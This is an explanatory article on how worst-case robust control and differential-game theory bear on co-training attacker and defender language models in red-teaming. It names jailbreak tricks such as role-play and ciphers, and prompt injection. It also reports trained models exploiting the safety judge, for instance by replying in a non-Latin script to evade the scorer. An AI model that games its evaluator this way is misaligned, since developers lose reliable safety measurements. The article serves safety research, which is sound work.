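# What worst-case robust control theory implies for learned adversaries in AI red-teaming

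## Red-teaming as a game between an attacker and a defender

Red-teaming means attacking a system so that its makers can find its faults before anyone else does. For a large language model, an attack is usually a prompt worded to make the model help with something it should refuse. In automated red-teaming, a second language model, the attacker, is trained to write these prompts. The defender is the model that developers are trying to make safe.

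Control engineers study a similar contest between a controller, which steers a machine, and a disturbance, which pushes it off course. They plan for the worst possible disturbance. The mathematics of this contest dates from the 1950s, and for some systems it gives exact answers about when the contest settles and how much protection the resulting controller offers. How much of this applies to two language models depends on how closely the two problems match.

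### The training loop

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete loop called Self-RedTeam. Each round starts with one of 26,000 seed requests. Half the seeds are harmful, such as a request for a program that deletes government files. The other half look similar but are harmless, such as a request for a program that reads public government files. The attacker rewrites the seed to make a harmful request stealthier or a harmless one look more suspicious. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and replies. A judge, the classifier WildGuard, then labels whether the prompt was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal.

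These labels determine a numerical reward for each model. The defender gains a fixed amount for a harmless reply and loses the same amount for a harmful one, and the attacker's reward is the reverse. A second term works the same way for refusals, with the defender gaining when it refuses a harmful prompt or answers a harmless one. Without the harmless seeds, the defender could win every round by refusing everything. Smaller terms reward tidy formatting and, for the attacker, keeping the intent of the seed. Finally, an update changes the models' parameters so that outputs with above-average reward become more likely.

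Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. It adjusts a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. A language model's policy is the probability it assigns to each continuation of a text. Developers usually also penalise the policy for drifting from a reference model, typically the model before this training. They measure the drift by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of a text's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference model, averaged over text that the trained policy writes. This penalty is called the KL penalty, and its weight is β.

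Developers can run this loop with one player fixed. The most common kind of safety training uses a fixed set of attacks and changes only the defender. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues point out in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) that such a defender remains vulnerable to attackers who change their methods. Developers can also freeze the defender and train an attacker to test it. *Steerable by Design* (2026), a paper on controlling which concepts a model writes about, trains a new attacker for every model, method and concept. Each attacker trains for 40 steps with 16 attempts per step, or 640 attempts in total, and a KL penalty of weight 0.01.

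The attacker and defender can also both be trained. Bullwinkel and colleagues alternate between training the attacker against a frozen defender and training the defender against a frozen attacker, for a set number of steps each. They train the attacker alone beforehand, because otherwise the defender tends to dominate. Liu and colleagues use a single model that takes turns playing attacker and defender, and they update both roles at once. Both methods are forms of co-training, in which each side trains against the current version of the other within the same run. The older practice of collecting attacks, patching the model and collecting again is not co-training. Liu and colleagues object that it leaves attackers fitted to obsolete weaknesses and defenders always lagging behind attackers.

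### A game small enough to solve by hand

Suppose an attacker knows two tricks, wrapping a request in role-play and writing it in cipher, and the defender can concentrate on resisting one of them. The table gives invented attack success rates, where the rate is the share of attempts in which the judge rates the reply unsafe.

| | Defender resists role-play | Defender resists ciphers |
|---|---|---|
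| **Attacker uses role-play** | 10% | 50% |
| **Attacker uses ciphers** | 40% | 20% |

The game is zero-sum, since whatever one side gains the other loses. A best response is the strategy that does best against an opponent's fixed strategy. Against a defender that resists role-play, the attacker's best response is the cipher, which succeeds 40% of the time. The defender's best response is then to resist ciphers instead, which lowers the success rate to 20%. The attacker returns to role-play, which now succeeds 50% of the time. The defender switches back, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

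An equilibrium, or saddle point, is a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only its own. This game has one only if the players may randomise. An attacker that uses role-play one time in three gets 30% whichever trick the defender resists, and a defender that splits its rounds evenly between the two tricks concedes 30% to either. This 30% is the value of the game, the payoff both players can secure when it doesn't matter who commits first.

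If neither side randomises, the order of moves matters a good deal. A defender that commits first concedes 40%, while an attacker that commits first gets only 20%. Mannini, Hespanha and Rawlings (2025) note in *Disturbance Attenuation for Linear Systems* that zero-sum games played in sequence often favour whoever moves second. With language models, there are two orders to consider. Within a single exchange, the defender moves second. *MAGIC* (2026), another co-training paper, models it as seeing the prompt and then choosing its best reply. In the choice of strategy, the defender moves first, because attackers choose their strategies after the model is released. *Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Control for Robust Contextual Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) uses this defender-first order for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads.

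A strategy's exploitability is how much a perfect opponent could gain against it, relative to the value of the game. A defender that always resists role-play has an exploitability of 10 points, because the cipher succeeds 40% of the time against it and the value is 30%. A player's best-response gap, written ε_A for the attacker and ε_D for the defender, is how far it falls short of its best response. An attacker that knows only role-play succeeds 10% of the time against that same defender, so its gap is 30 points. A developer who tests with this attacker will measure a 10% success rate, even though a better attacker could reach 40%.

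### Planning for the worst push

An autopilot reads instruments and moves an aircraft's control surfaces while gusts disturb its flight. Linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, the dominant design method of the 1960s and early 1970s, treats the gusts as random noise with known statistics and minimises the average cost. Robust control assumes only that the disturbance belongs to some set, and designs for the worst disturbance in that set. *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity* (Zames, 1981) gives an example from audio design, where the interference is often one of many possible narrow-band signals between 20 and 20,000 hertz, and the designer does not know which.

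The two approaches can give very different results. For example, a control loop might amplify disturbances tenfold in 1% of its frequency range and pass them through unchanged everywhere else. Noise spread evenly over the range would come out with about twice its energy (0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99), or about 1.4 times its amplitude. An opponent who concentrates the disturbance in that 1% would get ten times the amplitude. This factor of ten is the worst-case gain, the largest ratio of harm to disturbance size that the controlled system allows. Engineers call it the H-infinity norm, after the class of functions in which Zames posed the problem.

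Finding the controller with the smallest worst-case gain is hard to do directly. Bernhard (2015), in *Linear Quadratic Zero-Sum Two-Person Differential Games*, explains the usual way round. Pick a number γ, and let the disturbance play for

harm energy − γ² × disturbance energy.

If some controller always keeps this quantity at or below zero, then harm energy is at most γ² times disturbance energy, and the gain in amplitude is at most γ. The designer tries smaller and smaller values of γ until no controller works. The factor γ² is the penalty on each unit of disturbance energy, so a smaller γ makes the opponent more dangerous.

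Doyle (1996) writes in *Robust and optimal control* that the main motive for worst-case control was stability when the engineer's model of the machine is wrong, and concedes that assuming noise aimed at the worst frequency would otherwise seem misguided. A red-teaming attacker, unlike the wind, deliberately targets weaknesses, so the worst-case assumption suits language models better than it suited aircraft.

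### From pursuit games to learned disturbances

The attacker-defender game is older than worst-case robust control. In 1948 the mathematician Rufus Isaacs joined the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely on military problems for the US Air Force. According to MacTutor's *Rufus Philip Isaacs*, staff there kept proposing ways for a missile to chase an aircraft, then discarding them because each failed against some manoeuvre. Isaacs saw that nobody could find the best pursuit without also finding the best evasion. His first report on the subject, dated to November 1951 in Breitner's *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games*, included a driver trying to run down a pedestrian in an empty car park. Colleagues' comments included "Too hard" and "No existence theorem", and a journal rejected the work. Isaacs (1954), in *Differential Games II*, took up the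 definition of a differential game, in which two players continuously steer one moving system towards opposite ends. His book on the theory came out in 1965.

The complaint about existence had merit, because a differential game has a value only if the result is the same whichever player chooses a strategy first. Bernhard (2015), in *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games*, recounts how long it took mathematicians to settle which strategies to allow. He adds that there is no practical way to solve these games once the system has more than three or four dimensions. The exception is a linear system with quadratic costs, where a Riccati equation gives the solution and also shows how small the penalty on the attacker's effort can be before the solution fails.

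Control theorists tried to use game theory to design controllers in the 1960s, but Başar and Bernhard (2008), in *A General Introduction to Minimax (H∞-Optimal) Designs*, judge that it was then too young to give general methods. Zames instead approached the problem through frequency responses, and for some years solving it required heavy computation. Glover and Doyle published simple formulas in 1988, and around the same time other researchers connected the problem to linear-quadratic games. The first edition of Başar and Bernhard's *H∞-Optimal Control and Related Minimax Design Problems*, in 1991, developed the theory as a zero-sum game between controller and disturbance.

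In *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Morimoto and Doya (2000) replaced the formulas with learning. Their "actor" tried to balance a simulated pendulum while a "disturber" learned to upset it. Near the upright position, where the physics is almost linear, both came close to the strategies given by the Riccati equation, though the learning began from a controller already designed to be stable. They then trained a robust learner and an ordinary one to swing up a 1 kg pendulum. The ordinary learner needed fewer swings, but when they tripled the weight and raised the friction from 0.01 to 0.3, only the robust one got the pendulum up.

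In 2017, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* used the same idea to train an agent jointly with an adversary that applies forces to it. Lee (2025) continues this work with learned disturbances that act on the controlled machine's surroundings. In *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020) returned to the linear case to check whether such training is sound.

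### How the two problems correspond

| Robust control | Red-teaming |
|---|---|
| State of the machine | Conversation so far |
| Controller | Defender |
| Disturbance | Attacker |
| Error in the output | Harm, as the judge scores it |
| Price on the controller's effort | KL penalty on the defender |
| Disturbance price γ² | KL penalty on the attacker, with weight β |
| Worst-case gain | Worst-case unsafe rate |

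*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) jointly trains separate attacker and defender models and penalizes both for diverging from their reference models. Its attacker therefore maximizes reward minus a divergence penalty, much as the disturbance does in robust control, and a similar bound follows. Let harm be the probability of an unsafe reply, β the weight of the penalty, and K the attacker's KL divergence from its reference model. If no attacker can push harm − βK above v against a given defender, then an attacker at divergence K causes harm of at most v + βK.

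The bound weakens quickly as K grows. Suppose v = 0.05 and β = 0.01. If an attacker always sends one particular prompt, and the reference model gives that prompt a probability of one in a thousand, then K = ln 1000, or about 6.9, and the bound is 0.12. If the prompt is instead 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), each with a probability of one in a thousand, K rises to about 442 and the bound to 4.5, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The penalty also discourages a trained attacker from trying such prompts, but it doesn't apply to an outsider who types one in.

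This is part of a wider problem, which is that no natural norm measures the size of a prompt. Disturbance energy measures the disturbance itself, whereas KL divergence measures how unusual the attacker's distribution of prompts is, and a short, fluent, ordinary-looking request can do more damage than a page of noise. Harm also scales differently. In a linear system, doubling the disturbance doubles the error, without limit, so the ratio of error to disturbance summarizes the danger. An unsafe rate can't exceed 100%, so it can't keep growing in proportion to the attack.

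Text is also discrete, and changing one word of a prompt may do nothing or may reverse the reply. An attacker therefore has to search, whereas an engineer can make a push slightly stronger, see which way the error moves and calculate the worst direction. No one has equations for the defender comparable to the matrices that describe a linear machine, and a conversation has far more dimensions than Bernhard's three or four.

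A control engineer defines the error and measures it, while in red-teaming another fallible model, the judge, estimates the harm. Both players can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, so a guarantee about the game covers only the judge's scores. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that attackers in long conversations often began answering the harmful request themselves, so they give the attacker's prompt a score of zero when it contains signs of this, such as code blocks or numbered lists. They also cancel the defender's reward when it answers an English request largely in a non-Latin script, an easy way to evade the scorer. Liu and colleagues still saw improvement when they tested their defenders with judges not used in training, which is reassuring about their results, but the judge could still be wrong.

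*Out of Control* (2025) is more hopeful and argues that control theory, including differential games, can often provide a rigorous foundation for handling advanced AI. Control theory's notation carries over if we read the disturbance as an adversarial input. But its guarantees rest on assumptions about the system, and a language model as it stands meets few of them.

Four questions remain. The first is whether the red-teaming game has an equilibrium, and whether the defender's strategy there would be safe against every prompt, as a theorem by Liu and colleagues concludes under certain assumptions. The second is how much of that protection remains when the attacker and defender fall short of exact best responses by ε_A and ε_D, as they do in real training. The third is whether a trained attacker searches widely enough to find the prompts that matter. The fourth is whether a defender trained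 only against a weak attacker has become safe or has only learned to beat that attacker.

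## A linear system where the worst attacker can be computed

Zhang and colleagues studied adversarial training on linear systems with quadratic costs, where the worst disturbance has a formula. In their main worked example the state x is a single number, such as an aircraft's distance from its intended course. It changes in steps:

next state = Ax + Bu + Cw

Here u is the controller's correction and w is the disturbance's push. Each step adds a cost of

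Qx² + R_u u² − R_w w²

The controller acts to minimise the total over all steps, and the disturbance acts to maximise it. Q is the penalty on error and R_u is the penalty on the controller's effort. R_w, the penalty on the disturbance, was γ² in the earlier formula.

Each player follows a rule with one adjustable number, u = −Kx for the controller and w = −Lx for the disturbance. The state is then multiplied at every step by A − BK − CL, and the system is stable if this factor lies between −1 and 1. From a starting state of 1, the total cost of a stable pair is

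cost = (Q + R_u K² − R_w L²) / (1 − (A − BK − CL)²)

Neither player would do better at the equilibrium by using a more complicated rule than these linear ones. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Bu, Ratliff and Mesbahi, 2019) cites a theorem that the game has a unique saddle point for every starting state if and only if a pair of such linear rules forms a saddle point. The equilibrium controller also withstands disturbances that react to the state in nonlinear ways. All the costs below are calculated from a starting state of 1.

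### Solving for the equilibrium

Suppose that when both sides play perfectly from state x, the remaining cost is Px² for some number P. This must equal the cost of the current step plus the remaining cost from wherever the state lands:

Px² = min over u, max over w of [Qx² + R_u u² − R_w w² + P(Ax + Bu + Cw)²]

Take the disturbance's choice first, and write y for Ax + Bu, the point where the state would land without a push. The disturbance maximises P(y + Cw)² − R_w w², in which the coefficient of w² is C²P − R_w. If that coefficient is positive, pushing harder always pays for itself and the cost has no upper limit. If R_w is greater than C²P, the curve bends downwards and peaks at

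w = CPy / (R_w − C²P)

At this peak the remaining cost, after subtracting what the disturbance paid, is P̃y², where P̃ = R_w P / (R_w − C²P). The controller then chooses u to minimise R_u u² + P̃(Ax + Bu)². Substituting its best choice gives the scalar Riccati equation:

P = Q + A²P / (1 + (B²/R_u − C²/R_w)P)

The inner bracket compares how much each player can move the state relative to the penalty on its input. Once P is known, the equilibrium rules are K = ABP̃ / (R_u + B²P̃) and L = −CP(A − BK) / (R_w − C²P).

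When R_w exceeds C²P, the expression to be optimised curves upwards in u and downwards in w, so the order in which the players choose doesn't matter. In *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (2019), Zhang, Yang and Başar use this inequality as the standard sufficient condition for the game to have a value. In *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022), Lee, Zhang and colleagues prove that when the game also includes random noise, some controller keeps the cost finite if and only if the Riccati equation has a solution below the disturbance penalty. They add that most adversarial problems in machine learning have no formula for the worst attack.

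The worked example has A = 2.7, B = −0.45, C = −0.15, Q = R_u = 1 and R_w = 2.0736. Without control, the error would grow by a factor of 2.7 at every step. The Riccati equation becomes a quadratic with one positive root, P ≈ 33.97. C²P is then about 0.76, which is below R_w, and the formulas give K = −5.4957 and L = 0.8834. At each step, this controller would shrink the error to 23% of its previous size if there were no disturbance, and shrinks it to 36% under the worst disturbance.

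Lowering the disturbance penalty R_w raises P. At R_w = 0.8325, P reaches 37 and C²P equals R_w. Below that value of R_w, the game has no equilibrium, because disturbances can make the objective arbitrarily large whatever the controller does.

### The worst-case gain and its certificate

The same threshold appears if one fixes a controller and asks how badly a disturbance can hurt it. Under a steady push of size 1, the state settles at a distance of |C| / (1 − |A − BK|). (If A − BK is negative, the push has to alternate in direction.) The controller pays for this through the error and through its own effort, so with R_u = 1 the worst-case gain is

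|C| √(Q + K²) / (1 − |A − BK|)

The cost stays finite against every disturbance if this gain is below √R_w, which is 1.44 here. A controller that meets this condition is robustly stabilising. One that just keeps |A − BK| below 1 is stabilising, which guarantees a finite cost only when there is no disturbance. In the example, K is stabilising between −8.22 and −3.78, but robustly stabilising only between about −6.66 and −4.95.

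At the equilibrium the gain is about 1.08. The smallest possible gain is about 0.912, at K = −6, where the correction cancels the whole error in one step. Its square is about 0.83, which matches the critical penalty found earlier.

The bounded real lemma turns this test into a certificate. It asks for a positive number P such that, for every state x and push w that are not both zero,

(Q + R_u K²)x² − R_w w² + P(next state)² − Px² < 0

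Adding up this inequality over all steps cancels the P terms except at the two ends. Total harm is therefore at most R_w times the disturbance's total energy, plus P times the square of the starting state. The argument doesn't depend on how the disturbance chooses its pushes, so the bound covers even strategies that nobody has thought of.

For the equilibrium controller, P = 50 works, as does any P between about 34.0 and 84.6. With P = 50, the left-hand side is about −16.2x² − 3.4xw − 0.95w², which is negative unless x and w are both zero, because 4 × 16.2 × 0.95 is greater than 3.4². Checking this takes a few multiplications, however hard it was to find the controller. For K = −4.6, no P works.

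In *Policy Optimization for H₂ Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee*, Zhang, Hu and Başar (2019) state the lemma as an equivalence. For a stabilising controller, the gain is below the threshold if and only if a suitable Riccati solution exists, and if and only if such a P exists. So if there is no certificate P, the gain is too high. They also recall how a low gain protects against errors in the engineer's model. Such an error can act like a disturbance driven by the system's own output, and it cannot destabilise the loop if its gain is below the reciprocal of the worst-case gain. The equilibrium controller therefore tolerates modelling errors with a gain of up to about 0.92.

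Without the equations, an engineer has to estimate the gain by experiment. In *Model-Free μ Synthesis via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Keivan, Havens and colleagues (2021) do this by feeding inputs to a simulator and searching for the most damaging ones. They warn that the estimate will typically fall below the true gain, but safety requires an upper bound. Red-teaming a language model has the same bias, since the attacks it finds show only that the worst case is at least that bad. The gap between the worst attack found and the true worst case can be large. In *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies* (2020), controllers trained against a learned adversary either became unstable or performed much worse under worst-case disturbances that certified controllers survived.

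In this example, robustness adds little to the cost when there is no disturbance. The best controller for that case, K ≈ −5.20, has a cost of 32.2, while the equilibrium controller has a cost of 32.9. Under the worst disturbance, the equilibrium controller does better, with a cost of 34.0 compared to 35.5. Lee and colleagues bound the extra cost of the robust controller when there is no disturbance. They find that it grows roughly with the inverse square of the disturbance penalty R_w and is larger for systems that are harder to control. Halving R_w in the example raises the extra cost from 0.68 to 2.92, a little over four times.

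### A weak attacker ranks controllers wrongly

Suppose an engineer must choose between K = −4.6 and K = −6.6, and the worst-case gain must stay within a limit of 1.44. Only K = −6.6 meets the limit, with a worst-case gain of 1.37 compared with 1.91 for K = −4.6. With no disturbance, though, K = −4.6 performs better, with a cost function value of 36.7 compared with 48.1.

The engineer might test both controllers against a disturbance before choosing. The table gives the highest cost a disturbance can cause when |L| is capped at various levels, using the L that maximizes cost for each controller.

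| Largest permitted \|L\| | K = −4.6 | K = −6.6 | K = −5.4957 (equilibrium) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no disturbance) | 36.7 | 48.1 | 32.9 |
| 0.5 | 43.0 | 50.0 | 33.8 |
| 1 | 51.3 | 51.6 | 34.0 |
| 2 | 102.6 | 53.7 | 34.0 |
| No limit | infinite | 54.1 | 34.0 |

Up to a cap of 1, the test still favours the controller that can fail without limit. At that cap the two controllers score almost the same, and nothing in the scores suggests that this controller's cost diverges as L approaches 2.47, where the state stops shrinking.

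The cap of 1 also leaves very different best-response gaps for the two controllers. The disturbance falls short of its best response by 2.5 against K = −6.6 and by an infinite amount against K = −4.6. An engineer who measured ε_A on the sounder controller, K = −6.6, and assumed the same value for the other would badly underestimate the second gap.

Reusing an attack on a different controller without adapting it creates a further error. L = 1 is the strongest attack on K = −4.6 that this cap permits, but against K = −6.6 it lowers the cost from 48.1 to 43.1. The second controller overcorrects, sending the state past zero at each step, and the attack undoes some of the overshoot. An attack found on one controller can therefore make another look safer than it would with no attack.

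### Why alternating training fails

"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" (2017) introduced a scheme that alternates between the players. It holds K fixed while improving L for some number of steps, then holds L fixed while improving K. Each step follows the policy gradient, which is the slope of the cost with respect to the player's own parameter. Real learners estimate this slope from noisy trials. Zhang and colleagues supplied the exact slope to test the scheme under the best possible conditions, and found that it can still destabilise the system.

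Training can fail because of its starting point. One experiment began with K = −4.6 and no disturbance, which is stable, and then improved the disturbance gain L. Because this controller isn't robustly stabilising, the disturbance has no best response, and L went straight into the unstable region even with steps scaled by 10⁻¹⁰. Training can't continue from there because the cost is no longer well defined, and a physical machine might already be damaged.

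The cost doesn't reliably reveal the problem. Bu and colleagues point out that in this game the cost can stay finite when the system is unstable, because the penalty on the disturbance offsets the harm it does. With K = −4.6 and L ≈ 3.27, the two cancel exactly, so the total cost is zero even though the state grows by 12% at every step.

The other failure started from a robustly stabilising controller, K = −6.6. Zhang and colleagues gave each player 100 steps per turn, and the disturbance reached its best response, L = −2.56. The controller then trained against that fixed disturbance and made the system unstable, again no matter how small the step size.

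This happens because, at L = −2.56, the cost function subtracts a disturbance penalty of R_w L² ≈ 13.6 for each unit of x² and adds only 1 for the error. A large error therefore lowers the controller's cost by 12.6 per unit of x², before counting control effort. As K rises from −6.6, the cost falls from 54.1 to 12.5 at K = −5 and reaches zero near K = −3.55. It then falls without limit as K approaches −2.92, where the system becomes unstable. Above about K = −3.78, the controller can't stabilise the system without the frozen disturbance, which was chosen to worsen the old controller's overshoot but now happens to keep the error from growing.

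So a game with a good equilibrium can still break down when the players take turns making near-perfect best responses. The role-play and cipher game cycled under the same procedure, but its payoffs were bounded, so the players could keep playing.

### The double-loop algorithm

Zhang and colleagues fix the procedure by training the disturbance faster than the controller. An inner loop trains the disturbance until it is the best response to the current controller. An outer loop then updates the controller by one limited step, and the inner loop runs again, so the controller never trains against a fixed disturbance for long enough to exploit it.

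The controller's step uses the natural policy gradient, which rescales the ordinary slope to remove the effect of how much the state happens to vary. In the scalar game it is

new K = K − 2η[(R_u + B²P̃)K − ABP̃]

where P̃ comes from the worst disturbance against the current K. The step size η must be no larger than 1 / (2(R_u + B²P̃)). At that limit, the new K is the controller's best reply to the inflated future cost P̃.

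At K = −6.6, the step-size limit is about 0.018. Taking the largest allowed step each time moves K to −5.78, −5.52 and −5.496, and the worst-case cost falls from 54.1 to 35.0 and then to within 0.01 of the equilibrium value. If the first step were slightly more than twice as long, K would land above −4.95, outside the robust range.

Always lowering the cost may not keep a method inside that range. It does in ordinary one-player linear-quadratic control, because the cost climbs to infinity as the system approaches the edge of stability. Here the worst-case cost is only about 48.4 at the edge, near K = −4.95, which is lower than at K = −6.6. Just beyond the edge it is infinite.

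The step-size rule keeps each new controller within the robustness constraint, even though the cost function has no barrier at the constraint's boundary. Zhang, Hu and Başar developed the proof in 2019 for a related control problem. They insert the current controller's P, which certifies its robustness, into the bounded real lemma's inequality for the new controller. If the step is within the permitted size, the left-hand side is never positive. A small adjustment to P then makes it strictly negative, so the new controller has a certificate too. The same argument applies at every step of training, which matters if the learner is operating a real machine.

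By the convergence theorem, K converges to its equilibrium value if the first controller is robustly stabilising and η is within the limit. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of outer steps, and convergence is faster close to the equilibrium. One reviewer of Zhang and colleagues' paper considered the general rate slow, and noted that the faster Gauss-Newton version, which also rescales the step by the curvature, needs a model of the system.

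The theorem also assumes that the inner loop finds the exact best response each time, so that ε_A is zero. A separate result shows that the inner loop approaches this response at a linear rate, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. This holds if K is robustly stabilising, the step is small enough and the starting L is stable, as L = 0 is. High accuracy therefore takes little computation, but the error never reaches exactly zero in a finite number of steps, and the theorem doesn't establish how much error the outer loop can tolerate.

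Zhang and colleagues' simulations suggest that the outer loop can tolerate quite an inexact inner loop, though not predictably. From a robust start, taking one inner step per outer step worked well, as did updating both players simultaneously, but some runs with several inner steps failed. Zhang and colleagues could not say which conditions the simpler methods need. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) handles an inner loop with a stated error for another class of games, by treating the outer player's slope as inexact. For the one-player problem, *Robust Reinforcement Learning: A Case Study in Linear Quadratic Regulation* (Pang and Jiang, 2020) shows that small errors in each round of learning leave the result close to the optimum.

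A robust starting controller can be learned. Starting from K = −4.6, Zhang and colleagues raised and lowered K slightly, measured the worst-case gain each time, and moved K in the direction that reduced it. Once the gain was below the limit, even one-step alternating updates converged quickly to the equilibrium. This search requires measuring the gain accurately, which is easy with the equations and harder without them.

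### Other convergence results

In 2019, Zhang, Yang and Başar gave the first proof that policy gradients reach the equilibrium of this kind of game. They put the controller in the inner loop and the disturbance in the outer loop, and forced L back into a safe set whenever it left. They also assumed that Q exceeds R_w L² at the equilibrium, which ensures that a large error never benefits the controller. The worked example violates this assumption, since R_w L² is 1.62 and Q is 1. Bu and colleagues dropped both the assumption and the need to force L back into a safe set, and let either player take the outer loop, provided that training starts from suitable policies.

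*An Online Learning Approach for Two-Player Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (Wang, Sun and Malikopoulos, 2026) lets the players estimate A, B and C while they play. An estimate could describe a game with no equilibrium, so the algorithm moves each new estimate back towards the last safe one until R_w exceeds C²P by a set margin. The accumulated loss from learning then grows only with the square root of time. But the algorithm needs a safe model to start with, just as the double loop needs a safe controller.

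Another approach drops the explicit opponent and trains the controller to minimise the worst-case gain directly. Until recently, the known convergence rates for this approach only covered reaching a point where the slope is nearly zero. Wang and Tang (2026), in *Zeroth-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with Convex Liftings*, bound the number of measurements needed to get the gain within ε of the minimum, using only measured gains. This bound grows with the number of adjustable parameters and with 1/ε³, up to logarithmic factors. Their controller sees the full state. Soleymani and Jaillet (2026), in *Algorithmic Optimality Guarantees for Nonsmooth H∞ Output-Feedback Policy Search*, extend such guarantees to controllers that see only some measurements of the state. Both proofs rely on a hidden convex problem, which comes from the linear equations.

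### What does not carry over to language models

Co-training resembles the procedures above quite closely, whether it alternates between attacker and defender or updates both at once. The linear game gives a reason to worry about training the defender for long blocks against a frozen attacker, and to prefer small defender updates with a freshly trained attacker before each. It doesn't prove that either choice is right for a language model, because the proofs depend on features that language models lack.

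The single number P certifies a bound for every possible disturbance because the system is linear and the costs are quadratic. The clearest gap in red-teaming is that no one has an equivalent certificate, a function of a conversation that provably bounds the harm from every possible next prompt. Without one, a developer can't compute the worst attacker or measure ε_A directly, and a low attack success rate has the same weakness as the scores in the first three rows of the table.

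The starting condition is also hard to apply to AI red-teaming. The double-loop theorem requires a defender that is already robust, which the engineer can check before training begins. Training the attacker in advance, as Bullwinkel and colleagues do, doesn't meet this condition, because it strengthens the attacker rather than the defender. AI developers who wanted to begin with a robust defender would have no way to test for one.

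The KL penalty on the attacker also has no critical value here, because the unsafe rate is bounded and expected harm stays finite even if the penalty falls to zero. This rules out the explosive failures of the linear game, but it also removes the warning they give, so a defender with a serious vulnerability will keep training normally and report a finite score.

In the linear game, under mild conditions, a pair of policies where both slopes are zero and the resulting P is positive must be the equilibrium, so training that stops improving there has found it. Nobody has shown this for neural networks, where a zero slope may only mean that small changes to the attacker no longer help, even if a very different attack would do better.

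Actual red-teaming is often not quite zero-sum either. For example, Liu and colleagues reward the attacker for keeping the intent of the seed request, and the defender doesn't lose what the attacker gains from that. Mazumdar and colleagues (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, show that even in a linear system, once the players' goals are no longer exact opposites, policy gradients may fail to converge to an equilibrium no matter how close to it they start. In many of the games the researchers generated, the players' policies cycled instead, and their average policies were not an equilibrium.

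Theorems also exist for language-model agents, but their guarantees are weaker. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) proves that a sequence of cautious updates can lead to a policy whose score under random perturbation rarely falls far below its mean. Here, too, the starting policy has to be good enough, which in this case means that its scores vary little. But the perturbations come from a fixed probability distribution, and an attacker who searches for the rare bad case does not have to follow that distribution.

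## When the red-teaming game has an equilibrium, and what it guarantees

The linear game has an equilibrium when the disturbance penalty is above a calculable threshold. For games without a formula for such a threshold, mathematicians have to check whether it matters which player commits first.

### Isaacs's condition

Suppose a point moves along a line for one second at speed (u − v)². One player sets u to move the point as far as possible, and the other sets v to keep it still. Both numbers must lie between −1 and 1, and the players can change them at any moment. If the player who sets v can react to u, that player copies u and the point never moves. If that player has to commit first, the best choice is v = 0. The opponent then sets u to 1 or −1, and the point travels a distance of 1. *Zero-sum and nonzero-sum differential games without Isaacs condition* (2015) uses a game of this form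 to show that the order in which the players choose can change the result.

The lower value of a game is the payoff when the maximising player commits first, and the upper value is the payoff when the minimising player does. Here they are 0 and 1. The lower value cannot exceed the upper value because, as *Differential Hybrid Games* (2015) puts it, the player who chooses last has the advantage.

Isaacs's condition rules out such a gap. Let f be the velocity of the state x, which depends on the time t and on both inputs. Buckdahn, Li and Quincampoix (2012), in *Value Function of Differential Games without Isaacs Conditions*, require that for every time, state and direction p,

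max over u, min over v of f(t, x, u, v)·p = min over v, max over u of f(t, x, u, v)·p

The vector p stands for the slope of the game's value, so f·p is the rate at which the players' choices change the eventual payoff. The condition therefore requires the small game played at each instant to have a value. It holds whenever each input adds a separate term to the velocity, because neither player's best choice then depends on the other's. It fails for f = (u − v)², where the two sides of the condition are 0 and 1 when p = 1.

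To get from single instants to the whole game, mathematicians had to decide what a strategy may depend on. Robert Elliott and Nigel Kalton, in the 1970s, let a strategy be any rule that turns the opponent's input so far into an input of one's own, with no knowledge of the future. In the 1980s Lawrence Evans and Panagiotis Souganidis linked the values of such games to the equation that Isaacs had proposed:

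∂V/∂t + H(t, x, ∇V) = 0

Here V is the value, ∇V is its gradient, and H is either side of Isaacs's condition with p = ∇V. At the final time, V equals the payoff. Isaacs found the equation by intuition. Because V can have kinks, where it has no gradient, the justification came only decades later, with a weaker notion of solution that allows kinks, called the viscosity solution. The lower value is the only viscosity solution when H is the left-hand side of Isaacs's condition, and the upper value is the only one when H is the right-hand side. If the condition holds, the two equations are the same, so the two values are equal.

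This result doesn't depend much on Elliott and Kalton's definition. *Stochastic Perron's method and elementary strategies for zero-sum differential games* (2013) reaches the same conclusion when both players use feedback rules. *A strategy-based proof of the existence of the value* (Maldonado López and Oliu-Barton, 2013) avoids most of the theory of the equation by building strategies that come within any chosen ε of the value.

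If the condition fails, randomising can restore a value. Buckdahn and colleagues divide the game into short intervals and let both players randomise in each one, independently of the other's current choice. As the intervals shrink, the lower and upper values converge to the same number. In the example, the player who sets u can choose 1 or −1 by tossing a coin. The opponent can't see the result in time to copy it, so its best choice is v = 0, and the value is 1.

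### A defender that sees every prompt

In a single exchange with a language model, the defender's strategy is a rule that assigns a reply to every possible prompt. Write r(prompt, reply) for its reward. If the attacker commits first, the defender answers with the best available reply, so the attacker picks the prompt whose best reply earns the least. The payoff is

min over prompts of [max over replies of r(prompt, reply)]

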